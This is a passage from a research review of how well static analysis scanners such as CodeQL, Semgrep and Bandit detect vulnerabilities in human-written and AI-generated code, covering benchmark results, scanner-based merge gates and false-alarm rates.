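Newer releases still miss most known flaws. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a July 2025 release of CodeQL on 130 Java CVEs, all of weakness types for which CodeQL has queries. CodeQL found 20.0% of them, where a flaw counted as found if at least one reported data-flow path ran through code that the fix had changed. On average, only 5.5% of the reported paths did. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the free edition of Semgrep found none of the known flaws in four WordPress plugins, though it raised 19 other alerts. The sample is tiny, and according to the paper, other rule sets might do better.

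RealVuln is larger and also tests language models. Pellew and Raza labeled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps by hand in 26 deliberately vulnerable Python web applications. An alert matches a label if it gives the right file and an acceptable CWE number and is within 10 lines of the flaw. Unmatched alerts count as false. Pellew and Raza ran 15 scanners and left the rule-based ones on their default settings. The language models ran as agents that could search the code and run commands.

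| Scanner | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialized, uses language models | 80.9% | 38.8% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 49.8% | 78.5% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General language model | 26.3% | 92.7% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | Rule-based | 17.5% | 20.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | Rule-based | 16.7% | 28.2% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
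| SonarQube | Rule-based | 6.5% | 61.1% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

Pellew and Raza rank the scanners by F3, a variant of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. With P for precision and R for recall, the formula is:

F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this gives 10 × 0.785 × 0.498 / (9 × 0.785 + 0.498) = 0.517, or 51.7 out of 100.

Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, which sells the scanner at the top of the table. They disclose this and have published their labels, raw results and scoring code. Their scanner leads by a wide margin under F3 but falls to sixth under F1, behind five general models. The three rule-based tools score below all ten general models whichever measure is used.

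The recall and precision columns are more useful than F3 for someone running a gate. Semgrep found about one flaw in six, and four out of five of its alerts matched no labeled flaw. SonarQube's alerts matched labeled flaws more often, but it found only one flaw in fifteen.

Some features of the test probably favor the language models. The applications are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and all 26 total only about 20,000 lines. The labels also count missing authentication as a vulnerability even where the application omits it by design, and a pattern can hardly detect that. None of these features helps explain why Semgrep missed so many ordinary injection flaws.

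*We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* (Hasan), a later leaderboard from the same vendor, reports only recall. Semgrep found 19% of the vulnerabilities, Snyk 17% and SonarQube 6%. The best general model, GPT-5.5, found 58%. Recall had barely changed for the rule-based tools since the earlier results, while the best general model's recall had risen by about eight percentage points.

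### Alerts on code that is already fixed

The largest recent test raises doubt about many earlier detection rates. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, collected 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed snapshots from 1,116 C and C++ projects, with code dating from 2016 to 2025. They counted a snapshot as flagged if a scanner raised at least one relevant alert in any file the fix changed.

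| Scanner | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep, 2026, with 170 rules | 46.5% | 47.9% |

The rate at which CodeQL flagged vulnerable code (first column) nearly tripled in five years, but the rate at which it flagged repaired code (second column) rose just as fast. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable code noticeably more often than repaired code. An alert from any other scanner was almost no help in determining whether the known flaw was still there.

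One of the cases comes from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. CodeQL's 2024 release warned about a possible overflow, which counted as a detection because the file contained a known flaw. The known flaw actually involved an empty length field in a web request. The developers fixed it without changing the line CodeQL had flagged, so CodeQL gave the same warning afterwards. Tang and colleagues also examined the cases behind the steepest drops in score. In those cases, only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts touched a line that the fix had changed. They chose these cases because they were extreme, so the proportions may be higher elsewhere.

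Despite this comparison, the tools may have found some of the flaws. A scanner might flag the right line and still raise the alert after the repair, as SpotBugs did in Li's study, and an alert on fixed code might concern some other real flaw. Semgrep's row is the least reliable, because in 11 of the 20 groups of snapshots that the team inspected, the vulnerable and fixed scans covered different files. Still, a 20% detection rate under a file-level criterion is weak evidence that a tool finds vulnerabilities until someone has run the same scanner on the repaired code.

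Tang's team also checked whether the scans had worked properly. Every Semgrep run finished successfully, but 79% of them had parsing errors or rules that timed out. Those problems don't explain the result, because Semgrep was no better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code in the runs without them.

### Why the figures differ so much

CodeQL alone found 6.7% of the Java flaws in Li's study, 20.0% in Wang's and 38.7% of the 62 vulnerabilities in *QLPro* (2025). The studies used different CodeQL releases and different sets of flaws. Wang's team left out weakness types for which CodeQL has no queries, while Li's team kept them in. Li's team also counted a flaw as found only if CodeQL reported the right weakness in the right method, which is stricter than requiring a path through the changed code.

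Studies even disagree on which tool detects more flaws. Li and colleagues found that SpotBugs detected more than CodeQL, and Wang and colleagues found the reverse. Upgrading a tool can also make it miss vulnerabilities it used to detect. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 114 CodeQL versions in which this happened with 21 known vulnerabilities.

The language also matters, partly because C programs and web applications tend to have different flaws. Lipp's team saw especially poor results on the one C++ program in their set and suspected that the tools support C++ only superficially. Code written by a model is a separate category, and *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) puts CodeQL's recall on it at 34% and Semgrep's at 54%.

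CVE benchmarks may also make the tools look worse than they are in daily use. If a project scans its code and fixes what the scanner reports before release, those flaws never get a CVE number, so the catalog contains a disproportionate share of flaws that scanners miss. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyzer. None of these studies measured the size of this effect. It probably can't explain RealVuln's low figures, because the flaws in those applications were planted deliberately.

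### Which weaknesses the tools find

The tools do best on flaws that have a recognizable sign in one place in the code. In the OWASP suite, Li's team found that insecure cryptographic algorithms and weak random numbers were among the easiest flaws to detect. In RealVuln, the rule-based tools kept up with the language models only on flaws of this kind, such as passwords written into the source code.

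Injection flaws are harder to detect, even though taint tracking exists largely to find them. Pellew and Raza report that rule-based tools found 32% of SQL injections and 24% of command injections, while general language models found 95% and 83%. The default rules missed about two-thirds of the SQL injections, although few security policies suit a checker better than "no SQL built from user input".

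The tools did worse in Li's study on insecure deserialization, which lets an attacker run code by sending a program a specially prepared object. They had rules for this weakness but together missed 52 of 57 cases, most of them in jackson-databind. Searching for the usual function names finds some of these flaws, but finding most of them requires analyzing how data and control move through the program.

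In C, the tools did best on memory errors and on missing checks for exceptional conditions, such as a null pointer. Together, the six tools in Lipp's study found between 34% and 68% of the memory errors and between 41% and 76% of the missing checks, depending on the criterion. The tools found and correctly classified two of the 19 vulnerabilities that involved faulty control flow or unchecked input.

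A tool can have a rule for a weakness and still miss it. Li's team categorized the 117 Java flaws that every tool missed. For 90 of them, at least one tool had a relevant rule, but the rule was too crude. Another 24 were hard for any static check to find, for example because they depended on how much memory or time a request could use. No tool had a rule for the remaining 3.

### What more tools and better rules add

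Lipp's best combinations of scanners found 11 to 17 percentage points more of the vulnerabilities than the best single tool, but they also flagged about 15 points more of all functions. Fewer than 1 in 200 functions in those programs contained a known vulnerability, so nearly all the extra flags fell on functions without one. For a gate that blocks merges, that is a lot of extra flags for the gain in recall. Combining tools may still be worthwhile for a team without a budget for commercial ones, since the best combinations of free tools matched the commercial product on every criterion.

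Improving a tool's rules can find more vulnerabilities than adding more tools. Bennett and colleagues studied the flaws that their four scanners had missed and wrote new Semgrep rules for the missing patterns. The new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from about 16% to 44.7%, which is more than all four original tools found together. In *QLPro*, CodeQL found 41 of the 62 vulnerabilities with rules that language models wrote, compared with 24 with the official rules.

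Such gains tend to shrink on new code. Bennett's team derived its rules from flaws the tools had missed, so 44.7% probably overstates what the rules would find elsewhere. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, measured a similar drop for rules meant to reduce false alarms. They reviewed 500 false reports from CodeQL's ten noisiest Java queries and rewrote the queries to exclude the patterns they saw. The new queries removed 81.8% of those 500 reports but only 15.8% of all reports from the same ten queries, because many exclusions were specific to one project. The new queries also removed one of the eight reports that matched a known vulnerability.

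Coding agents can do some of the adapting. Sajadi's team gave agents a false alarm from another project and one of the rewritten queries as a template, and the agents successfully adjusted the query in more than half of 50 tasks. Without a template, they succeeded 28% of the time.

Widening a rule can lower precision, too. Wang and colleagues also tested IRIS, a system that has a language model choose the sources and sinks for CodeQL's taint tracking. IRIS raised recall on the 130 Java CVEs from 20.0% to 35.4%, but average precision fell from 5.5% to 3.1%.

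QLCoder, built by Wang's team, instead writes a narrow CodeQL query for each known flaw. A language model reads the CVE description and the fix, drafts a query, and revises it after trial runs on both versions of the program. These queries found 80.0% of the same 130 flaws, with an average precision of 67%. The comparison with CodeQL's 20.0% is uneven because the model could see the description and fix for each flaw while writing its query. The result does show that CodeQL's engine can express most of these flaws and that its general queries miss them. Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average, so a team could turn its own past vulnerabilities into rules that catch the same mistake if an agent makes it again. One of the queries also led Wang's team to two previously unknown bugs in other projects.

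## How many violations the tools find in AI-written code

Detection rates vary even more on generated code than on human-written code. In two sets of Python programs written by the same model, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 4% of the insecure programs in one set and 94% in the other. Most of that difference comes from the choice of tasks, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows what the researchers asked the model to write.

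### How often agents' code is insecure

Weak checkers matter because agents often write insecure code. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recreated 105 situations in which a human programmer had introduced a memory-safety vulnerability into one of 41 C and C++ projects. The agent received the code as it stood just before the mistake and was asked to make the same change. To count as correct and secure, a solution had to match the original change's behavior in the project's tests, withstand an input known to trigger the original vulnerability, and raise no new Semgrep alert. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-agent, a free program that lets a model edit a repository, met all three requirements in 23.8% of tasks. Its code worked in 46.7% of tasks, so about half of its working solutions failed the security checks.

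The Semgrep condition makes that figure less certain. When Chen's team checked 120 flagged programs by hand, they judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under particular conditions and 49.6% not vulnerable. Semgrep's alerts disqualified only 4.9% of solutions overall, so false alarms can't have lowered the average success rate much. But solutions with new flaws that Semgrep missed counted as secure, and nobody knows how many there were.

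Those were 2025 models, but newer ones still write a lot of insecure code when the prompt doesn't mention security. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested six commercial models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, for *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026). On average, 21.8% of the programs were safe when the prompt left security out, and 84.3% when it asked for secure code. The lower figure probably exaggerates the problem, because some of the prompts request a dangerous function by name. Both figures also depend on a small language model trained to judge which programs were safe, and it makes mistakes.

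*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that all the frontier agents tested also copied flaws from the surrounding code. In real C and C++ repositories, their rate of secure solutions was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure, and 39 to 55 points lower when the instructions also told them to follow the repository's conventions. A copied flaw will often have the same form as the original, so a checker that missed the original will probably miss the copy.

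### Prevalence figures that come from a scanner

Many published figures for how often AI-written code is insecure are counts of alerts from static tools. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Ehsan Firouzi and Mohammad Ghafari list nine studies of generated code that appeared in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static tools to evaluate the code, and four of those included no manual inspection.

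In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) used CodeQL to scan 7,703 public GitHub files containing a comment that credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. They report that 87.9% of the files had no identifiable vulnerability with a CWE number. This means only that CodeQL raised no such alert on those files, and the share without flaws could be quite different. CodeQL flagged 16% to 19% of the Python files, depending on the AI tool, but only about 9% of the JavaScript files. This may be because the models write worse Python or because CodeQL's Python queries match more often.

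A scanner doesn't count weaknesses it has no rule for. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) set out to measure the 25 most dangerous weakness types, but CodeQL covered only some of them, so the study also used GPT-4o to look for flaws. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) acknowledges that a static tool can bias the result, but still uses static tools because their output is repeatable.

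### Generated samples that people judged

Firouzi and Ghafari relied on human reviewers instead. GPT-4o had written 1,080 Python programs for 108 tasks, using a prompt that makes the model criticize and improve its own code. Each task targets one weakness. One reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task. They agreed almost completely on the programs both had checked. The review found the target weakness in 39% of the 1,080 programs.

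CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable programs, with a precision of 67%. Semgrep detected 54%, with a precision of 52%. Both tools flagged 30% of the vulnerable programs, so a team that acted on findings from either tool would catch about 58%, four points more than with Semgrep alone.

Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs, almost exactly the true share of vulnerable ones, but it often flagged the wrong programs. Its recall and precision imply that it missed about 194 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 safe ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so a study that reported only the total would have made Semgrep look accurate.

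These results cover one older model and one weakness per program. Both tools also reported many other weaknesses, but nobody checked whether those alerts were right. Firouzi and Ghafari report that CodeQL agreed with the reviewers on 61% of programs, but their recall and precision figures imply about 68%, so one of the published numbers looks wrong.

In a smaller test, CodeQL flagged a larger share of secure programs than insecure ones. Xu and colleagues labeled 142 generated Python programs by hand, 60 of them insecure. CodeQL flagged 20 of the 60 insecure programs and 41 of the 82 secure ones, though the sample is small enough that chance could explain part of the difference. On a larger set of 400 insecure and 400 secure programs, it flagged 150 and 148 respectively, so its alerts were almost no help in telling the two groups apart. Xu's team ran these comparisons to justify using a language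 model as their judge. They also tested a static tool that did better, the Insecure Code Detector (ICD) from Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark, which flagged 41 of the 60 insecure programs and 37 of the 82 secure ones.

### Alerts compared with tests and exploits

Reviewers can disagree about what counts as insecure, but a test or an attack gives a definite answer for the cases it covers. Before giving any alerts to the models, Lunghi and colleagues compared the alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with test or attack results on two Python benchmarks, and with a language model's judgment on a third.

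SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks built around the CWE Top 25, a list of dangerous software weaknesses. Each task has ordinary tests and security tests, and a program counts as insecure if it fails at least one security test. Many of the listed weaknesses have no recognizable pattern in the code.

Each BaxBench task requires a complete web backend. The benchmark starts each application in a container, tests its functions, and then attacks it. An application counts as insecure if at least one attack succeeds. Lunghi's team used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file.

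RiskyPy's 73 tasks were selected because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a trial model's solution to each one, so the benchmark favors those two tools. A language model decides whether each program is secure. On the 50 programs that two engineers labeled, its verdicts matched one engineer's 74% of the time and the other's 72%, which is more often than the engineers agreed with each other.

DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was the strongest of the three models tested. The table covers only its working programs, pooled over three runs, and "I" stands for "insecure". The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

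| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure (I) | Flagged | Flagged and I | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 215 | 12 | 9 | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 68 | 57 | 22 | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 96 | 189 | 90 | 93.8% | 47.6% |

The tools flagged almost nothing on SecEvalPlus but flagged nine in ten programs on RiskyPy, whether secure or not. Neither result helps much in deciding which programs to merge.

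BaxBench shows how one unsuitable rule can make a gate less useful. The specification requires each server to accept connections from outside its container, but Semgrep has a rule against that setting, and it produced the most frequent alert. A team could turn the rule off, but the remaining rules might catch little. Bandit, which ran without low-severity and low-confidence alerts, flagged only 2 of the 166 working applications.

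### What a gate removes

Suppose a team discards every flagged program and merges the rest. On SecEvalPlus, this removes 9 of DeepSeek's 215 insecure programs and 3 of its 132 secure ones. The insecure share barely changes:

Before: 215 / 347 = 62.0%

After: (215 − 9) / (347 − 12) = 206 / 335 = 61.5%

On BaxBench, the gate removes 22 of the 68 exploitable applications, but it also removes 35 of the 98 others, and the insecure share rises slightly:

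Before: 68 / 166 = 41.0%

After: (68 − 22) / (166 − 57) = 46 / 109 = 42.2%

The gate stops 22 exploitable applications, but the team still needs those features, so the agent has to write them again. If the new versions are insecure as often as the old ones and pass through the same gate, about 42% of the applications the team finally merges will be exploitable, which is about the same share as if the team had discarded applications at random.

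On RiskyPy, the gate lowers the insecure share from 45.5% to 27.3% (6 of the 22 programs that pass), but it also rejects 99 of the 115 secure programs.

The same calculation works for any gate. Let p be the insecure share before the gate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then:

Insecure share after = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The gate lowers the insecure share only if r is greater than f, meaning that it flags insecure programs more often than secure ones. Recall alone can't show this. Here is the calculation for all the generated code so far that has both labels and alerts:

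| Code and checker | Recall (r) | False positive rate (f) | Insecure before | Insecure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari, Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 39% | 30% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 39% | 32% |
| Xu and colleagues, 142 programs, ICD | 68% | 45% | 42% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues, 142 programs, CodeQL | 33% | 50% | 42% | 49% |
| SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 2% | 62.0% | 61.5% |
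| BaxBench, Semgrep and Bandit | 32% | 36% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy, Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 86% | 45.5% | 27.3% |

In the best cases, the gate cuts the insecure share by somewhat more than a third, and in two cases it makes the share slightly or clearly worse. Even after the most effective gates, more than a quarter of the remaining programs are insecure. These benchmarks use tasks that invite security mistakes, so the shares would probably be lower in everyday work, where much of the code has little to do with security. The gate wouldn't necessarily distinguish secure code from insecure code any better there.

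The calculation also assumes that the team throws flagged code away. If an agent repairs it instead, the outcome depends on how good the repairs are.

### Exploitable code that passed the scan

Another way to test these checks is to attack only the code that passes them. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) scanned 1,355 Python samples with Bandit and Semgrep, and neither tool flagged 654 of them. A small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, then searched those 654 and proposed 394 possible weaknesses in 235 files. A second agent using the same model wrote an attack for each one and ran it in an isolated container. Each stage ran five times, and a weakness counted as confirmed only if at least three runs succeeded.

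The attacks confirmed weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of those that had passed the scan. Counting partial evidence raises this to 95 files, or 14.5%. No attack worked on 208 of the 394 candidates, and another 46 couldn't be tested reliably.

The 14.5% can't be taken as the rate at which clean code is exploitable. It could be too low, because the second agent attacked only what the first had proposed. It could also be too high, because two agents built on the same model may share the same mistakes. Pourleyli's team point to the weak random number generators, where the attacks confirmed every candidate. To "exploit" one of these, the second agent often only had to show that the generator wasn't designed for security, which the first agent had already recognized from the code.

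The samples also come from three security datasets, not from working agents. RedCode, a set of scenarios that test whether coding agents will run risky code, accounts for 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. CyberNative, the dataset that Pourleyli's team describe as model-generated, accounts for 12. In SecurityEval, a hand-curated set of programming tasks, the attacks confirmed 2 of 37 candidates. The study shows that code can pass a scan and still have exploitable flaws, but not how many a team with a coding agent should expect.

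The kinds of flaw are more useful to know than the rate. The largest group, with 27 confirmed cases, let an attacker exhaust the program's memory or computing time. Others were password hashes that an attacker can compute too quickly, file paths that lead outside their intended folder, and missing authorization checks. Neither scanner raised any alerts for weak password hashing or missing authorization in the 1,355 samples. The authorization cases fit the point in *SPLASH* about missing checks.

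The two scanners checked the whole collection in 77 seconds. Attacking the code took the agents nearly 29 hours and 96 million tokens, the small units of text that models process.

### Flaws that a solver proved

Blain and Noiseux, whose solver found the allocation overflow, report the lowest detection rate. They had five models write 250 programs and analyzed them with COBALT, their company's product. COBALT uses its own patterns to find suspicious code, then uses a solver to search for an input that triggers the fault. It reported problems in 162 programs and found such an input for 90 of them. Blain and Noiseux say that six industry tools together caught only 2 of the 90.

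Semgrep's two hits were coincidental, because it flagged an unsafe text-copying function in those programs, not the overflow that the solver had found. CodeQL flagged none of the 90.

The result depends heavily on how Blain and Noiseux define a flaw. They count a program as vulnerable only if their own tool, COBALT, flags it, so the count leaves out any flaw that another scanner finds and COBALT misses. Most of their argument concerns the allocation overflow, which they proved only for 32-bit arithmetic. That limitation doesn't apply to the 22 of the 90 programs written in Python, where ordinary integers don't wrap around. Blain and Noiseux also tested seven findings by running the code and triggered real faults in six, but they picked the seven themselves, and some were ordinary flaws such as SQL injection.

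The paper's summary also reports that six tools combined flagged only 7.6% of the programs, but that figure (19 of 250) covers only Semgrep and Bandit. Three C analyzers ran only on the 87 C programs, and CodeQL ran only on the 90 programs with solver-proven flaws.

Blain and Noiseux then gave the models their own flawed programs and asked for a security review. The models recognized 70 of 89 as vulnerable. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* reports a similar result for newer agents, which in 69.9% of reviews on average identified the vulnerabilities they had introduced. Blain and Noiseux included no clean programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. Their result therefore doesn't show that a team should replace its scanner with a model.

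Xu and colleagues did include clean programs when they tested language models as judges. On their set of 400 insecure and 400 secure programs, GPT-5.5 flagged 365 of the insecure ones but also 305 of the secure ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 352 insecure programs and 247 secure ones. These models missed far fewer flaws than CodeQL, but using them to block code would have rejected most of the secure programs. A much smaller model, trained on examples from the same dataset, did best, flagging 388 insecure programs and 24 secure ones. It was still clearly better than either static tool on the 142 hand-labeled programs, which were less like its training data, flagging 47 of 60 insecure programs and 10 of 82 secure ones.

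### Whether stronger models leave flaws that are harder to match

A checker's recall could fall as models improve, if the models stop making easily matched mistakes sooner than other kinds. They might instead make fewer mistakes of every kind, and recall would then stay about the same.

The three models that Lunghi and colleagues tested give a mixed picture. The table runs from the weakest model to the strongest.

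| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Insecure share | 87.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | Recall | 5.6% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | Insecure share | 66.7% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| BaxBench | Recall | 87.5% | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | Insecure share | 56.6% | 58.0% | 45.5% |
| RiskyPy | Recall | 80.0% | 81.0% | 93.8% |

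DeepSeek's working programs were insecure least often on all three benchmarks. Recall fell on two of them and rose on the third, but none of these trends is strong evidence. On SecEvalPlus, recall fell from 5 flagged programs out of 89 to 9 out of 215, which could easily be chance. The steep drop on BaxBench starts from a model that produced only eight working but insecure applications. The rise on RiskyPy may have occurred because its makers kept only tasks on which the scanners had flagged code from the stronger of two trial models. DeepSeek also differs from the two Qwen models in maker, age and size, so Lunghi's team can't attribute the differences to capability.

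Work on newer models gives only indirect evidence of how many violations the tools would find. *SecureVibe* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes, a set of 186 realistic programming tasks that *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced. Some of the model's working solutions were still insecure, and in those cases it had less often planned, coded and tested for the security requirements that the task left unstated. Such flaws may well be omissions, which are hard for a rule to match, but the comparison covers how the agent worked, not what a scanner would have flagged.

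A strong model could still leave many flaws that no general pattern can detect. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) examines 50 vulnerabilities and finds that 21 of them (42%) have no general pattern that even an idealized static analyzer could use to detect them. The finding isn't specific to AI-written code, so it can't show whether that share grows as models improve.

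None of the late-2026 results found so far distinguishes a general fall in mistakes from a shift toward mistakes that are harder for scanners to match. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give successive models from one family the same tasks, check every program with the same independent oracle, and compare the scanner's recall for each type of weakness. Until someone does this, a team that upgrades its agent has no good reason to assume the old detection rate still holds.

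## False alarms and why developers dismiss alerts

When an agent breaks policies less often, a larger share of the checker's alerts are false, even though the checker hasn't changed. People who see mostly false alerts stop reading them carefully, so a real violation can get through after the checker has flagged it.

### Why most alerts are false when violations are rare

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 20 of which contain a violation, and the checker has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. These rates are generous because they make the checker ten times as likely to flag a violation as a compliant change, while the best tool in the studies of AI-written code was only about three times as likely.

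| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change breaks the policy | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Change complies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 59 alerts are real, so precision is 17%. The 5% looks small, but it applies to 980 changes, while the 50% applies to only 20. With p for the share of changes that break the policy, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

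Precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]

The ratio of true to false alerts shows more clearly where the problem comes from:

True alerts / false alerts = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / f] = (20 / 980) × (0.50 / 0.05) = 10 / 49

The first factor depends only on the agent and the second only on the checker. If the agent improves and the checker stays the same, precision falls:

| Violations in 1,000 changes | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
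|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| 40 | 20 | 48 | 29% |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

Doubling recall and halving the false positive rate have the same effect on precision. With 20 violations, either change raises precision from 17% to 29%. But doubling recall would find all 20 violations and add 10 alerts to review, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 25 alerts without finding any more violations.

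False positive rates also add up across rules. If each of 100 rules independently misfires on one compliant change in 2,000, the whole set flags about 4.9% of compliant changes. The set would then perform roughly like the checker in this example, even though each rule would look excellent on its own.

The review load grows with the number of changes. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to judge an alert. In the example, 200 changes a week produce about 12 alerts, which take two hours to review. If agents raise the volume to 2,000 changes a week, the team gets 118 alerts and needs almost 20 hours to find 20 violations. A more careful agent would hardly reduce this load. With only 2 violations per 1,000 changes at that volume, reviewers would still spend about 17 hours a week to find two violations, because nearly all the alerts would come from compliant changes.

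### What share of real alerts is false

The widely repeated figure that only 8–30% of static analysis warnings are relevant to security can't come from the sixth Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE VI), although Pellew and Raza attribute it to both SATE V and SATE VI. In these expositions, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had toolmakers run their products on the same programs. Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) explain in *SATE VI Report* that they analyzed only the warnings related to bugs they had collected or planted, so they have no figure for warnings in general.

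That leaves SATE V or an earlier round. From the second round on, NIST's analysts rated a random sample of 30 warnings from each tool, weighted toward severe ones. If the 8–30% comes from such samples, it doesn't describe all of a tool's warnings. A warning can also be correct without being relevant to security.

In SATE VI, NIST's analysts compared each tool's warnings on a buggy version and a repaired version of Wireshark, a program that analyzes network traffic. On the program's 49 real bugs, the tools made 34 correct detections in total, and in 9 of those cases the tool gave the same warning on the repaired code. On 26 planted bugs, this happened in only 4 of 61 detections. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.) False alarm rates measured on planted bugs are therefore probably too low.

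Delaitre and colleagues suggest combining independent tools, because a bug that two of them report is more likely to be real. A team that acted only on bugs that two tools reported would see fewer false alarms but miss more real bugs. Even without that requirement, the tools that found anything in Wireshark had an average recall of only 16%.

Other published shares are higher, but they measure different things. Sajadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of C and C++ code in which more than 76% of warnings were irrelevant to the vulnerability under review, though some may have pointed to other real flaws. Pellew and Raza cite a report in which the company Ghost Security classified 91% of 2,166 findings as noise while promoting a different kind of security testing.

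Semgrep's precision of about 20% in RealVuln was measured on applications full of deliberate flaws. Ordinary code has far fewer flaws, so by the arithmetic above, precision there would probably be lower.

### Why CodeQL raises false alarms

Sajadi's team studied why CodeQL's ten noisiest Java queries produced false reports before rewriting the queries. They ran the queries on 167 program versions, each with a known vulnerability, and read the code behind 50 randomly chosen false reports per query. In most cases the query had matched the pattern it was designed to find, but something else in the project made the code safe.

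| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A check or limit that CodeQL missed makes the code safe | 36.6% | A name from a web request decides which database files Apache Jena deletes, but the program first checks the name against its own list of datasets |
| The code runs where attackers can't reach it | 29.4% | An offline evaluation tool in Apache Tika builds SQL from local log files |
| CodeQL misjudged who controls the data or who can see the output | 27.6% | Apache Kylin copies a file to a path taken from a request, but only administrators can send that request |
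| CodeQL missed that the program releases a lock | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases it in a cleanup block that always runs |
| The data's destination is harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes data to an internal stream, not to a web page |

The second and third causes are hard to fix with better data-flow analysis. CodeQL traced the path in Kylin correctly, but the path is a vulnerability only if the project doesn't trust its administrators, which is a policy decision.

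The causes also differ by query. Half of the false SQL reports were in tests, examples and other non-production code. For a query about users bypassing security checks, 48 of the 50 reports involved requests that influenced which code ran but did not bypass any security check.

The log injection query, which flags user input written to a log, raised 11,613 of the 19,456 false alerts from the ten queries, or about 60%. A team that doesn't care about this weakness could turn the query off and remove more false alarms than all the rewritten queries did. The study doesn't show how many real flaws the team would then miss, because the benchmark has no known log injection vulnerabilities.

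As described earlier, the rewritten queries removed 81.8% of the reviewed reports but only 15.8% overall. Some exclusions carried over to other code much better than others:

| Reason for excluding a report | Removed from the reviewed sample | Removed from all reports by the same queries |
|---|---|---|
| The request only chooses which code runs | 64% | 54% |
| A cleanup block releases the lock | 80% | 49% |
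| Non-production code | 78% | 8.1% |
| Only authorized users can reach the code | 88% | 2.7% |
| The program validates the value first | 95% | 1.6% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the first counts only false alarms with the stated cause, while the second also includes false alarms with other causes. Even so, limited access was a cause of about a quarter of the reviewed false alarms, far more than the 2.7% removed overall. The lock exclusion matches a structure that looks much the same in any Java program. The exclusion for authorized users is mostly a list of class and method names that the reviewers had found to be protected, and other projects use different names.

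The exclusions also hid some real findings. The new queries kept 49 of the 56 reports that matched a known vulnerability, which is the "7/8" in the paper's abstract. Excluding non-production code caused some of the losses, although skipping test folders is one of the most natural ways to reduce a scanner's alerts.

### What developers do with alerts

*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, a 2013 study by Johnson and colleagues, found that developers often ignore warnings that are hard to understand, fit badly into their work or don't lead to an obvious fix, according to a summary by Sajadi and colleagues. Removing false alarms would solve only part of this problem, because developers may ignore accurate alerts for the same reasons.

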